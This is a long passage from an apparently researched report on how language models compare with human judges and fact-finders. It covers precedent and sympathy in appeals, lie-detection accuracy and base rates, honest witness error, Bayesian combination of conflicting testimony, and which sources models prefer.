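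GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. It received a statement of agreed facts, both sides' briefs and the tribunal's statute in full. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long to include with the rest, so it worked from its own summaries of them.

The table shows how much more or less often GPT-4o upheld the conviction than the judges and students did, in percentage points.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o compared with judges | GPT-4o compared with students |
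|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding the conviction | Sympathetic | +60 | +9 |
| Upholding the conviction | Unsympathetic | −4 | +4 |
| Reversing the conviction | Sympathetic | −3 | +20 |
| Reversing the conviction | Unsympathetic | −16 | +11 |

The only statistically significant difference is the 60-point one, in the version where the precedent was unfavorable to a sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld his conviction every time, while the judges did so 40% of the time. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

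GPT-4o followed precedent less faithfully than this one comparison suggests. It upheld 98% of the convictions when the precedent supported upholding them, but still upheld about 76% when the precedent supported reversal. That is a drop of 22 points, compared with about 32 for the students. *Judge AI* suggests that GPT-4o may lean towards upholding convictions because appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review. The 76% are also hard to call errors, because the precedents were only persuasive and a judge could lawfully have declined to follow them.

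Newer models gave mixed results on the same case. Llama 4 Scout responded to sympathy, and in one set of runs GPT-4.1 tended to do the opposite of what the precedent suggested. Gemini 3 Pro, which could read all the documents in full, followed precedent and ignored sympathy. It also differed from the human judges by an average of about 60 percentage points, compared with 21 for GPT-4o.

### Whether following the rule is always right

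Whether that difference from human judges is good or bad depends on how judges should decide cases, which is an old dispute. Formalists think judges should apply legal rules and precedents. Realists such as Frank argue that judges also respond to morality, policy and sympathy, and many realists think judges should sometimes depart from a rule that would produce a bad result.

*Judge AI* takes the realist side, with some hesitation. It argues that if GPT-4o were the better judge, the law students who decided like GPT-4o would also be better judges than the professionals, which few people would accept. But students could be better at following a precedent in a one-hour exercise and worse at nearly everything else a judge does. The students also resembled GPT-4o only in the outcomes they reached, since they discussed policy in 63% of their explanations and GPT-4o never did.

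Bail decisions in New York show why the dispute is hard to settle. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. *Judge AI* recounts that Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a statistical model could predict this risk well enough to cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The model did better partly because many judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the offence, which the law was meant to exclude. A formalist would say the judges undermined the law and jailed people unnecessarily. A realist could reply that judges who depart from a statute in this way prevent outcomes the public would not tolerate.

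In the keys case, suppose an ambulance takes the tenant to hospital on 30 May and the tenant returns the keys on 1 June. Everyone agrees on these facts, and the lease makes no exception for illness. The rule is clear and the tenant owes June's rent, but many people would think it wrong to make the tenant pay.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied this kind of conflict between a rule and fairness. They ran six experiments with short written scenarios and collected about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

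The human participants balanced law and justice, while the models mostly followed whichever one the instructions named and disregarded the other. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when the prompt told them to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than the humans. They also varied much less than the humans from one decision to the next. This is consistent with the instability that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found, because their questions came from cases in which the legal arguments themselves were close.

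Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* summarises related work on contracts. In that work, people sometimes gave up their rights or shared a loss when the other party faced real hardship, but GPT-4o almost never shared a loss. It treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally right.

Telling a model to be flexible may not be enough to make it depart from precedent. In *Judge AI*, the researchers told GPT-4o to take a legal realist approach to the sympathetic officer's case. The model still upheld the conviction every time, and used the language of policy and accountability to defend the precedent.

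The meaning of r, the chance of applying the rule correctly, therefore depends on the kind of case. When a rule is clear and nothing weighs against applying it, the answer key is uncontroversial and the best models tested score close to 100%. For a standard, r depends heavily on whose interpretation the key uses. In the hospital case, an evaluator has to decide whether the correct answer is the one the lease gives or the one that seems fair before measuring r. A model that always enforced the lease would score 100% under the first key and zero under the second.

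In the vignettes, changing the instructions was enough to switch the models from law to justice, so whoever wrote the instructions had already made much of the decision. This fits Coan and Surden's (2024) argument in *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* that AI moves value judgments to another stage of the process rather than removing them. A judge who makes an exception has to defend it in a particular case, while a person who writes a prompt may settle the same question for thousands of cases without seeing any of them. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said that in a close case he would want a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

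An organisation that wants its model to make allowances can write them into the rule, for example by giving tenants an extra week if they were in hospital on the deadline. The model would then probably apply the exception as reliably as it applies the deadline. But the exception gives other tenants a reason to say they were in hospital, and someone will have to decide whether to believe them.

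## Judging whether a witness is telling the truth

In the contested keys case, someone has to decide whether to believe the neighbour. Psychologists have studied a simplified version of this task for decades. They record some people lying and others telling the truth, then ask strangers to judge who is lying. Researchers have recently given the same kinds of recordings and transcripts to language models, which lets us compare people and models directly.

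### How well people do

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 others. The judges had no special training or equipment and did not know the speakers. They were correct about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

In 20 comparisons, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, assessed the same statements no more accurately than people without that background. Across the wider set of studies, the experts were more sceptical, calling about 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for everyone else.

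In experiments, seeing a speaker has done little to help people judge whether the speaker is telling the truth, though courts attach a lot of importance to it. Some American jury instructions mention the witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand", and appeals judges defer to trial judges partly because the trial judge was in the room. People who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Those who only listened were right 53% of the time, and those who could both see and hear the speaker 54%. In studies that compared formats directly, people who read a transcript did better than people who watched silent video, and not significantly worse than people who both saw and heard the speaker. A model that works from a transcript therefore misses little that people are known to use well.

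Demeanour can also mislead. People watching silent video judged 47% of statements true when the speaker had a reason to want to be believed, compared with 54% when the speaker had no such reason. Most witnesses in a real dispute want to be believed. The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes also make lies easier to spot.

The poor results could be because people look for the wrong cues or because there are few good cues to find. Hartwig and Bond tested both explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011). According to *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), Hartwig and Bond concluded that people mostly rely on valid cues but the cues are weak. If so, neither training people nor using a more powerful model can make judgments based on demeanour much more accurate.

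The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks people tell lies from truths better than chance only because a few very bad liars give themselves away. He writes in *Deception and Deception Detection* that most people lie fairly well, and that how honest someone seems has little to do with whether they are honest. His truth-default theory explains why people recognise truths more often than lies. Most communication is honest, so people presume honesty until something makes them suspicious. This presumption saves a lot of effort and is usually right, but it leaves them open to the occasional lie.

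### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Truth bias is a tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants, and lie bias is the opposite. Researchers usually measure both by the share of statements a judge calls true, but that share must be compared with the base rate, the proportion of statements that are lies. A judge who calls 90% of statements true shows a large truth bias if half of them are lies, but not if only 10% are.

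The base rate also affects accuracy. Park and Levine put the relationship in a formula:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

The table applies it to the average person in Bond and DePaulo's studies and to two invented judges.

| Judge | Truths recognised | Lies recognised | Accuracy if 10% are lies | Accuracy if 50% are lies | Accuracy if 90% are lies |
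|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 61% | 47% | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| Trusting judge | 95% | 13% | 87% | 54% | 21% |
| Suspicious judge | 20% | 88% | 27% | 54% | 81% |

Most experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies, so all three judges would each score 54%. But in an office where one claimant in ten lies, the trusting judge would be right 87% of the time and the suspicious judge 27%.

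The formula assumes that judges do not become more suspicious when lies are more common, and it has held up fairly well. Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the proportion of lies in three experiments, and in each one accuracy rose steadily with the share of honest statements (*The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, 2014).

Even highly accurate judgments of honesty can include many false accusations, and modestly accurate ones certainly do. Suppose 1,000 people make claims and 100 of them lie. The average person would call 47 of the liars and 351 of the honest claimants dishonest, so only about 12% of the accusations would be correct.

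Nobody knows the base rate in most real disputes, and it depends on how the dispute arises. If the landlord and the tenant contradict each other about the date, at least one of them must be wrong. A judge who assessed their statements separately and believed nearly everyone would believe both, and so could not settle the date. In an asylum or benefits claim, there may be no opposing witness, so the decision-maker's general tendency to believe or disbelieve people can settle the case.

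### Language models as lie detectors

Early results showed a strong truth bias in chatbots. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) drew on nearly 1,000 judgments from people and from chatbots of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. People called 59% to 64% of the statements true, depending on the prompt, and the chatbots 67% to 99%. GPT-4 also did not raise the possibility of deception unless asked, so an office that asks a model to summarise a claim may be wrong to assume it will mention anything suspicious.

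*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reports that the chatbots in those early tests recognised about 1% of the lies when the prompt was neutral and 45% when it said that half the statements were lies.

Barkett and colleagues then tested eight models, most of them newer, on 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half made up. They used three prompts, one neutral, one with a warning that the text might be deceptive, and one with the true proportion of fakes. With the warning, GPT-4.1 called 93% of the reviews genuine and was right 55% of the time. OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, called 49.5% genuine and was right 74.5% of the time.

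On average, models that reason in this way called 59% of reviews true, compared with 71% for models that do not. But with every prompt, DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, called more reviews true than its non-reasoning counterpart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of the reviews true with a neutral prompt, but only 29% with a prompt that mentioned deception. Its accuracy also fell, from 69.5% to 59.5%.

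The o3 result is well above the human average, but the reviews have been public since 2011 and the models may have seen them in training. Barkett and colleagues believe any effect of this was negligible, though they did not test for it.

The bias can reverse when the material changes. *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which gemini-1.5-flash, a Google model, judged audio and video recordings. When people described their feelings about friends, the model called 72% of the statements true and was right 57.5% of the time. When an interrogator asked people whether they had cheated, it called more than three quarters of them liars.

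*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an article from Michigan State University, describes a study in which an AI model recognised 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. These rates are very close to those of the suspicious judge in the table. In another set of interviews, with a realistic proportion of liars, its accuracy fell to 15.9%. Telling the model to act as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

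The same model therefore tended to judge people truthful in one setting and deceptive in another. The experiments do not show why, though it may be because interrogations resemble the many stories in which the person being questioned turns out to be guilty. An organisation that tested a model only on friendly conversations would learn little about how it treats people who deny wrongdoing.

### A theory changes the answers more than the accuracy

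Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tried giving models a psychological theory of lying. They used 700 statements: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, testimony from court trials, and two sets of interviews in which students denied cheating in a trivia game. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each judged every statement under each of seven theories. The prompt always summarised the theory, and in half the runs the model also received six passages from the theory's main publications. This produced 39,200 judgments.

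The models' overall accuracy was 54.6%, almost the same as the human average, and the extra passages did not change it. The choice of theory strongly affected how often they called a statement true. They did so 32% of the time with the verifiability approach, which says that honest people offer details someone could check, and 88% of the time with truth-default theory.

The table shows results for four of the seven theories. A judge who can detect lies should have a much higher figure in the second column than in the third.

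| Theory in the prompt | Truths called true | Lies called true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | 39.4% | 21.7% | 55.2% |
| Details and complications | 54.8% | 35.4% | 58.8% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 58.3% | 59.9% | 50.9% |
| Truth-default theory | 88.7% | 87.2% | 57.9% |

Truth-default theory gave the second-highest accuracy of the seven theories, but the models using it hardly distinguished truths from lies. Their accuracy was that high only because 416 of the 700 statements were true. A program that always answered "true" would have scored 59.4%, higher than the models did with any theory. This result counts little against truth-default theory, which says that people catch lies mainly through evidence and confessions, because the models had neither.

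Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for what to answer when they had little to go on, rather than more information about a statement. That fits most of the results, although the two theories about what people say did somewhat better. With "details and complications", which predicts that honest accounts will be fuller and messier, the models judged 54.8% of truths but only 35.4% of lies to be true. The people in Bond and DePaulo's studies judged about 61% of truths and 53% of lies to be true, though they were judging different statements.

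Every run included some theory, so the experiment cannot show how the models would have done with none. Newer models have also overtaken all four. But the experiment does show how easily a prompt can change who gets believed. A benefits office that added a sentence about checkable details to its prompt might start disbelieving many more claimants, even if nobody there had decided to be stricter. Human officials also differ in how trusting they are, but a claimant who meets a suspicious official may get a more trusting one on appeal. That chance largely disappears if the appeal goes to the same model with the same prompt.

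### Why trained classifiers score higher

Most automated lie detection instead uses a classifier, a program that sorts statements into truthful and deceptive. Researchers collect statements already labelled as one or the other, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), Loconte, Festor and colleagues reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of this research. They pooled the results of 3,653 classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on equal numbers of truths and lies (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%).

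That is much better than unaided people do, but about the same as the roughly 70% people reach when they score statements by hand against a structured list of verbal signs. More advanced software has made little difference. Language models that researchers had trained further on labelled lies did 3.5 percentage points better than older statistical methods, while large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted, did 1.2 points worse. Only 12 reports used large language models, and the search for studies ended in March 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the newest systems.

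A classifier trained on labelled examples learns how truths and lies differ in a particular collection and how common the lies are, which helps it decide how readily to label a statement a lie. A language model prompted without such examples has to rely on general ideas about lying and guess how common lies are in the collection. Markowitz and Levine cite experiments by Miah and colleagues (2025) in which language models did better when the prompt included a few labelled examples.

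Some of what a classifier learns may have nothing to do with lying. Barkett and colleagues used hotel reviews from the collection that researchers in this field reuse most, and about a quarter of the 289 reports draw on it. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, while paid workers on another website wrote the fakes, so a classifier could score well by learning to tell the two groups of writers apart.

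Performance on new material is therefore a better guide. Researchers had tested only 24% of the models on a separate dataset, where accuracy was an average of 4.7 points lower and in some studies fell to chance. For instance, a classifier that could detect false opinions failed to detect false statements about what people intended to do.

Accuracy varies around that average depending on the setting. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte, Festor and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 80.5% for data from online experiments and 62% for data from in-person experiments. The in-person estimate is very uncertain, but in-person experiments are more like a witness interview.

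An insurer that bought such a classifier would probably have no reliable collection of its own customers' lies to train it on. If 100 of 1,000 claimants were lying, even a classifier that kept its 74.4% accuracy for both truths and lies would flag about 74 liars and 230 honest people, so roughly three accusations in four would be wrong. Pfründer and colleagues also found that rewording a statement can mislead a trained classifier.

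Adding a human reviewer may not improve AI lie detection. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which classifiers reached 69% to 77% accuracy on interview transcripts, compared with 55% for laypeople and 59% for experts. In the paper's own experiment, 373 people judged statements with advice from a fictitious AI system that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. People followed the more accurate system more closely, but they departed further from its advice when it was confident, particularly when it classified a statement as a lie. Human involvement either made the results worse or did not improve them.

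The experiment used equal numbers of truths and lies, which makes reluctance to accuse people look like a mistake. If only one claimant in ten lies, the same reluctance could prevent many false accusations. An organisation would need to know how often its own claimants lie before it could say whether its reviewers were improving the decisions.

### Knowing who actually lied

All these scores depend on having the right labels, or ground truth, and in this field the labels are often unreliable. Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) used statements that someone could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video that the researchers also had.

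In a further 38%, researchers told some participants to lie and others to tell the truth, then assumed they complied. But a person inventing a story may borrow most of it from real experience, and a person telling the truth may add false details. Classifiers scored 5.7 points higher on such data than on fully verifiable statements, so the pooled figure may be somewhat too high.

About 26% of the reports inferred who was lying from other evidence, such as annotators' opinions. If human judges are right 54% of the time, their opinions are a poor standard for judging a machine's answers.

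The court testimony that Markowitz and Levine used has a related problem. Loconte, Festor and colleagues cite trial transcripts as an example of material where researchers infer deception from the court's decision. Miah and colleagues' models reached nearly 80% accuracy on this testimony, but they may have detected lies or may have matched the courts' views of who seemed guilty. If a court wrongly disbelieved an honest defendant, a model that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

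This is hard to fix because the most realistic lies are usually impossible to verify. Real witnesses have a lot at stake, choose for themselves whether to lie, and mix true and false details. In an experiment, researchers can know what happened, for example by staging and recording an event, but the participants have much less to lose.

The experiments also tend to study a simpler kind of lie than the ones in real disputes. Nearly two thirds of the reports concern fabrication, in which someone makes up an account. In everyday life, people more often put a false detail into a story that is otherwise true. The tenant may describe the move accurately and change only the date. A classifier that labels the statement mostly true could be accurate about the statement as a whole without helping the landlord, who needs to know whether the date is true.

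### Witnesses who are honest and wrong

Lying means trying to make someone believe what you know to be false. A neighbour who sincerely remembers the wrong day is not lying, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag the mistake. A decision that relied on the neighbour's date would still be wrong.

Honest witnesses can misperceive what happened. The neighbour may have seen the tenant from across the street in poor light, or watched them hand over an envelope and assumed it held the keys. Honest witnesses can also misremember. Someone may remember the handover clearly but place it on the wrong weekend, especially if the landlord complains only months later.

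Other people can change a witness's memory without meaning to. If the tenant asks, "You remember me giving the keys back on the Friday, don't you?", the neighbour may later recall the day as something they noticed themselves. An investigator can do the same by asking what time on Friday the handover took place.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 neighbours in similar cases each give a date. Five of them lie, and 19 of the other 95 are honestly mistaken. Improving lie detection from 54% to 100% accuracy would catch all five liars, but 19 of the remaining 95 statements would still give the wrong date.

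Methods that look for signs of real experience may even make honest errors more convincing. Under one such method, Reality Monitoring, accounts of real events are expected to contain more sensory detail and context than invented ones. A neighbour who did see the handover can describe the tenant's coat and what they said, because the event was real, but those details do not help to show whether the handover was on 30 May or 2 June.

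A fact-finder can ask how far away the neighbour was standing, when they first mentioned the date to anyone, and what they connect it with. Another person can check an answer such as "It was the day before my daughter's birthday." A model could ask such questions in an interview or look for the answers in a file. Lie-detection scores do not measure how well it would do this, because they cover only one of the skills needed to judge credibility.

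### Whether a full file makes the task easier

Lie-detection experiments usually provide a single statement and nothing to compare it with. Real fact-finders can often check a story against documents and other witnesses, and ask the speaker to explain gaps. A model's score on isolated statements may therefore understate how well it could do with the same evidence and the chance to ask questions.

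Research on how people discover lies in daily life supports the objection. Levine writes that people discover most lies afterwards, through a confession or contradicting evidence, and very few by watching the speaker closely. Knowing the context and asking questions that draw out useful information also improve accuracy. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, calls fact-checking the gold standard for deciding whether information is accurate.

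In the keys case, a dated photograph of the empty flat with the keys on the landlord's desk would be more useful than any assessment of the neighbour's honesty. The photograph would also help if the neighbour were sincere but mistaken. A language model can compare every date in a 300-page file in a few minutes, which may be an advantage over a busy official. Spotting a liar is a different skill from deciding how much the photograph adds, or how much less weight to give two witnesses if they have talked to each other.

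But extra context does not always improve judgments. Gemini-1.5-flash did worse than chance on some interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. In the 2026 experiments, the models also read transcripts that included the interviewer's questions, and they disbelieved about 28% of the honest students in those interviews even with truth-default theory in the prompt. This is only a partial test of the objection, because the transcripts gave the models more to read but no independent evidence.

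The officials in Shaw and Kaye's asylum cases had whole files, yet most of their overturned refusals came from wrongly disbelieving the applicant. Some disputes also have almost no evidence beyond testimony. A refugee may have fled without documents, or only one person may have heard a manager's remark. In those cases the decision-maker is not much better off than the participants in a lie-detection experiment, so an accuracy of around 55% is a more realistic guide.

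Consistency is a less reliable check than it seems. Honest people leave things out, confuse dates and tell a story differently the second time, and liars can rehearse a consistent story. A model that reads every page will probably find more contradictions than a tired official. If honest applicants contradict themselves almost as often as dishonest ones, treating each contradiction as a reason for disbelief will mostly produce more wrongful refusals.

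## Combining evidence that conflicts

After hearing the tenant, the landlord and the neighbour and deciding how far to trust each, a decision-maker may still need one answer about the date. Two people who agree on how far to trust each witness can reach different answers if they combine the statements differently.

### Bayes' rule

The standard mathematical method is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%. In this form the rule is:

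odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1, even if it is striking, doesn't change the probability of the claim.

The claim in the keys case is that the tenant returned the keys by 31 May. The table starts from even odds and adds one statement at a time, using invented probabilities.

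| Evidence | Probability if the keys came back on time | Probability if they did not | Likelihood ratio | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant says they were on time | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.61 |
| Landlord denies it | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Neighbour supports the tenant | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.77 |

The final odds are 1 × 1.58 × 0.53 × 4, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.77.

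The tenant's and landlord's statements nearly cancel each other out. Each has an interest in the answer and might well say the same thing whatever happened, so neither statement is very informative. The neighbour's statement counts for more because, on these numbers, a neighbour seldom backs a tenant who was late. The 0.20 covers both neighbours who lie for a friend and those who misremember the weekend, so the calculation does not need to separate them.

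The starting odds also matter. If four tenants in five return their keys on time and the decision-maker starts from that rate, the same three statements give 93%. Many people would object to judging this tenant by what other tenants do, which is one reason to start from even odds.

### Witnesses who repeat each other

Suppose the neighbour saw nothing and says "30 May" only because the tenant told them that date. The neighbour would say the same thing whether or not the tenant returned the keys on time. Since the calculation already includes the tenant's statement, the neighbour's ratio falls from 4 to 1, and the result stays at about 0.45.

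A decision-maker who did not ask how the neighbour knew would reach 0.77 instead. The neighbour may be honest in both versions, so assessing their honesty would not reveal the mistake.

Multiplying the ratios is therefore safe only if each one allows for the evidence already counted. The neighbour's ratio should measure how much more likely their statement is if the keys came back on time than if they did not, given what the tenant has already said. Two witnesses' statements can also be dependent even if the witnesses never talked. If two neighbours both date the handover by a street party that they wrongly think took place on 30 May, their agreement adds little.

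Much evidence is partly new and partly a repeat of other evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact weights for a simple case in which one source issues three reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. The table shows how much weight three matching reports should get, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated. The last column applies those weights to a claim that starts with a 50% probability of being true.

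| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 65% |

A correlation of only 0.3 removes about two thirds of what the second and third reports would otherwise have added.

It is also a mistake to assume too readily that one report merely repeats another. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that treating a relayed report as a new observation can count the same evidence twice, while the opposite error can discard evidence. If the neighbour did watch the handover but also discussed it with the tenant, ignoring the neighbour's account would be unfair to the tenant.

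A witness can be independent on one point and not on another. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) says the same about articles, which can share a source for one claim and have separate sources for another. If the neighbour saw the keys change hands but learned the date from the tenant, the neighbour's account is good evidence of a handover but almost no extra evidence that it happened on 30 May.

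### Charts and networks

The American law professor John Henry Wigmore wanted lawyers to draw these links. In *The Problem of Proof* (1913), he described a chart in which numbered symbols stand for items of evidence. Lines lead from each item to whatever it supports or undermines, ending at the fact in dispute. Other marks record how strongly the person drawing the chart believes each step, but the method involves no arithmetic. Wigmore thought people could use the chart to see what they believed and why, but not to work out what they ought to believe.

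David Schum, who trained as a psychologist, combined this kind of chart with probability. In *The Evidential Foundations of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994), he asked separately whether a witness believes what they are saying, whether they based that belief on what they saw rather than what they expected or wanted, and whether they could see well enough. He also showed how evidence weakens along a chain of inferences.

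The neighbour's ratio of 4 could come from such a chain. Suppose the neighbour says they saw the tenant hand the landlord an envelope on 30 May. They would say this with probability 0.80 if it happened and 0.05 if it did not, so their statement has a ratio of 16 for the handover. But the envelope might have held something else. Suppose that a tenant who returned the keys on time certainly handed over an envelope that day, and that a tenant who did not had a 20% chance of handing one over for another reason. Then:

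P(statement | keys on time) = 0.80

P(statement | keys not on time) = (0.20 × 0.80) + (0.80 × 0.05) = 0.20

The ratio for the keys is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. Even a neighbour who never lied or made a mistake could raise it only to 5, because the remaining doubt is about what was in the envelope. Asking the neighbour what was inside would help more here than judging credibility better.

Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, do such calculations for a whole case. Each point in the network represents something uncertain, such as the date of the handover or what the neighbour will say. Arrows show which points depend directly on which others, and a table at each point gives the probabilities. An arrow from the tenant's statement to the neighbour's would stop the network from counting the tenant's story twice.

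The arrows also reduce the number of probabilities needed. Ten yes-or-no matters that might all affect one another require 1,023 probabilities, but 40 are enough if each matter depends directly on at most two others. A real case still takes a great deal of work. Kadane and Schum wrote a whole book, *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Sacco and Vanzetti Evidence* (1996), to chart and analyse nearly 400 items of evidence from one American murder case.

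The usual objection is that nobody knows the numbers. Nobody has statistics on how often late tenants claim to have been on time, so the 0.60 in the keys calculation is a guess, and writing it as a decimal can make it look better founded than it is. In *R v Adams* (1996), a rape case in which the defence had taken the jury through Bayes' rule step by step, the English Court of Appeal strongly disapproved of asking jurors to weigh evidence by formula.

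The calculation is still useful when the numbers are rough. Changing the neighbour's ratio from 4 to 3 lowers the result from 0.77 to 0.71, while discovering that the neighbour is repeating the tenant lowers it to 0.45. In this case, identifying how the pieces of evidence depend on each other matters much more than estimating the ratios precisely.

### Stories and explanations

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors reach a verdict by building a story, which seems closer to what people do than multiplying ratios. In their model, jurors first arrange the evidence into an account of what happened and why, then learn what the possible verdicts mean, and finally choose the verdict that best fits the story. They are more confident if the story covers the evidence, is coherent and has no good alternative.

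In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), Pennington and Hastie showed people from a jury pool a three-hour film of a murder trial and asked them to explain their verdicts aloud. People who chose different verdicts told different stories about the same testimony. Nearly half of the events they described were not in the testimony. The jurors had inferred them, often to explain what someone wanted or intended.

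A second experiment, in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), tested whether the story affects the verdict. Participants heard the same evidence in a murder case, but Pennington and Hastie presented each side's evidence either in the order of the events or witness by witness, which makes the story harder to follow. The table shows how many participants convicted.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
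|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

Changing only the order of both sides' evidence could therefore move the conviction rate by as much as 47 percentage points, from 31% to 78%. Under Bayes' rule, order makes no difference, because multiplying the same ratios in any order gives the same answer.

Some legal scholars think comparing explanations is also the right way to find facts. *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* (Allen and Pardo, 2019) argues that fact-finders at a trial compare the parties' competing accounts and ask which better explains the evidence. On this view, the landlord has to explain why the neighbour remembers a handover in May. If the landlord says the neighbour actually saw the tenant bring back a borrowed ladder, an investigator can check that, but can't tell from a likelihood ratio of 4 what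 to look for.

Defenders of probability reply that "better explains" must be spelled out, and that a good explanation is often just one that was fairly probable to begin with and makes the evidence probable. They also warn that a good story can persuade people more than the evidence warrants, as the 1988 experiment suggests. On both approaches, if what the tenant told the neighbour fully explains the neighbour's statement, that statement is no reason to prefer the tenant's account.

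The choice of method for testing AI depends partly on the material. Researchers who invent a case can set the probabilities and calculate the exact probability a model should assign to a disputed fact. They can't do this with a real tenancy file, but they can still check whether the model accounted for two statements having the same source, and whether it explained any document that didn't fit its conclusion.

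### How often judges and juries agree

If people who hear the same evidence often reach different conclusions, it would be unreasonable to expect a model to match all of them. The best-known figures on this come from *The American Jury* (1966), for which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in 3,576 US criminal jury trials what verdict they would have given without a jury.

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the criminal trials, if each hung jury counts as half a conviction and half an acquittal. They agreed on conviction in 64% and on acquittal in 14%. In 19% the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in 3% the jury convicted someone the judge would have acquitted. In civil trials, judges and juries also agreed on who should win 78% of the time.

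The figure for criminal trials is less impressive than it looks, because judges and juries both usually favored conviction. The judges would have convicted in 83% of trials, and the juries convicted in 67%. If both had decided at random, with those conviction rates, they would still have agreed about 61% of the time.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because judge and jury can both believe the same mistaken eyewitness. But if every case has one correct verdict, either the judge or the jury must be wrong in each of the 22% of trials where they disagree, so the average of their error rates is at least 11%.

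Kalven and Zeisel traced about a third of the disagreements to the evidence alone and about a fifth to values alone, such as sympathy for the defendant or dislike of the law. The rest involved both. They suggested that jurors follow their sentiments mainly when close evidence gives them room to.

Later studies found similar results in criminal cases. *Trial Complexity* (Heuer and Penrod, 1994) reported that judges and juries agreed in about 74% of criminal trials and 63% of civil ones, although its sample was much smaller. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg and colleagues, 2005) covered more than 300 trials in four places and found essentially the same rate as Kalven and Zeisel. When the evidence was of middling strength, judges tended to convict more often than juries.

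### Which sources language models prefer

Researchers who study how language models combine evidence mostly use short made-up claims rather than case files. With made-up claims, they know exactly what each source said and can change one detail at a time.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings, companies and other things. Each pair was presented as two short tables, which might list different professions for the same person, and the model had to choose between them. The tables came first without sources and then with invented ones, so that any change in the model's answer was due to the source. Each pair also appeared in both orders.

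All 13 models preferred a fact with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government bodies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

This ranking is reasonable for looking up when a building opened, since a public registry is usually more reliable than a stranger's post. It would be more troubling in a dispute between a government department and a benefit claimant, because the department is both the more official source and a party to the case. Schuster and colleagues did not test such disputes or let the models reason step by step before answering, so a current model reading a claim file might behave differently.

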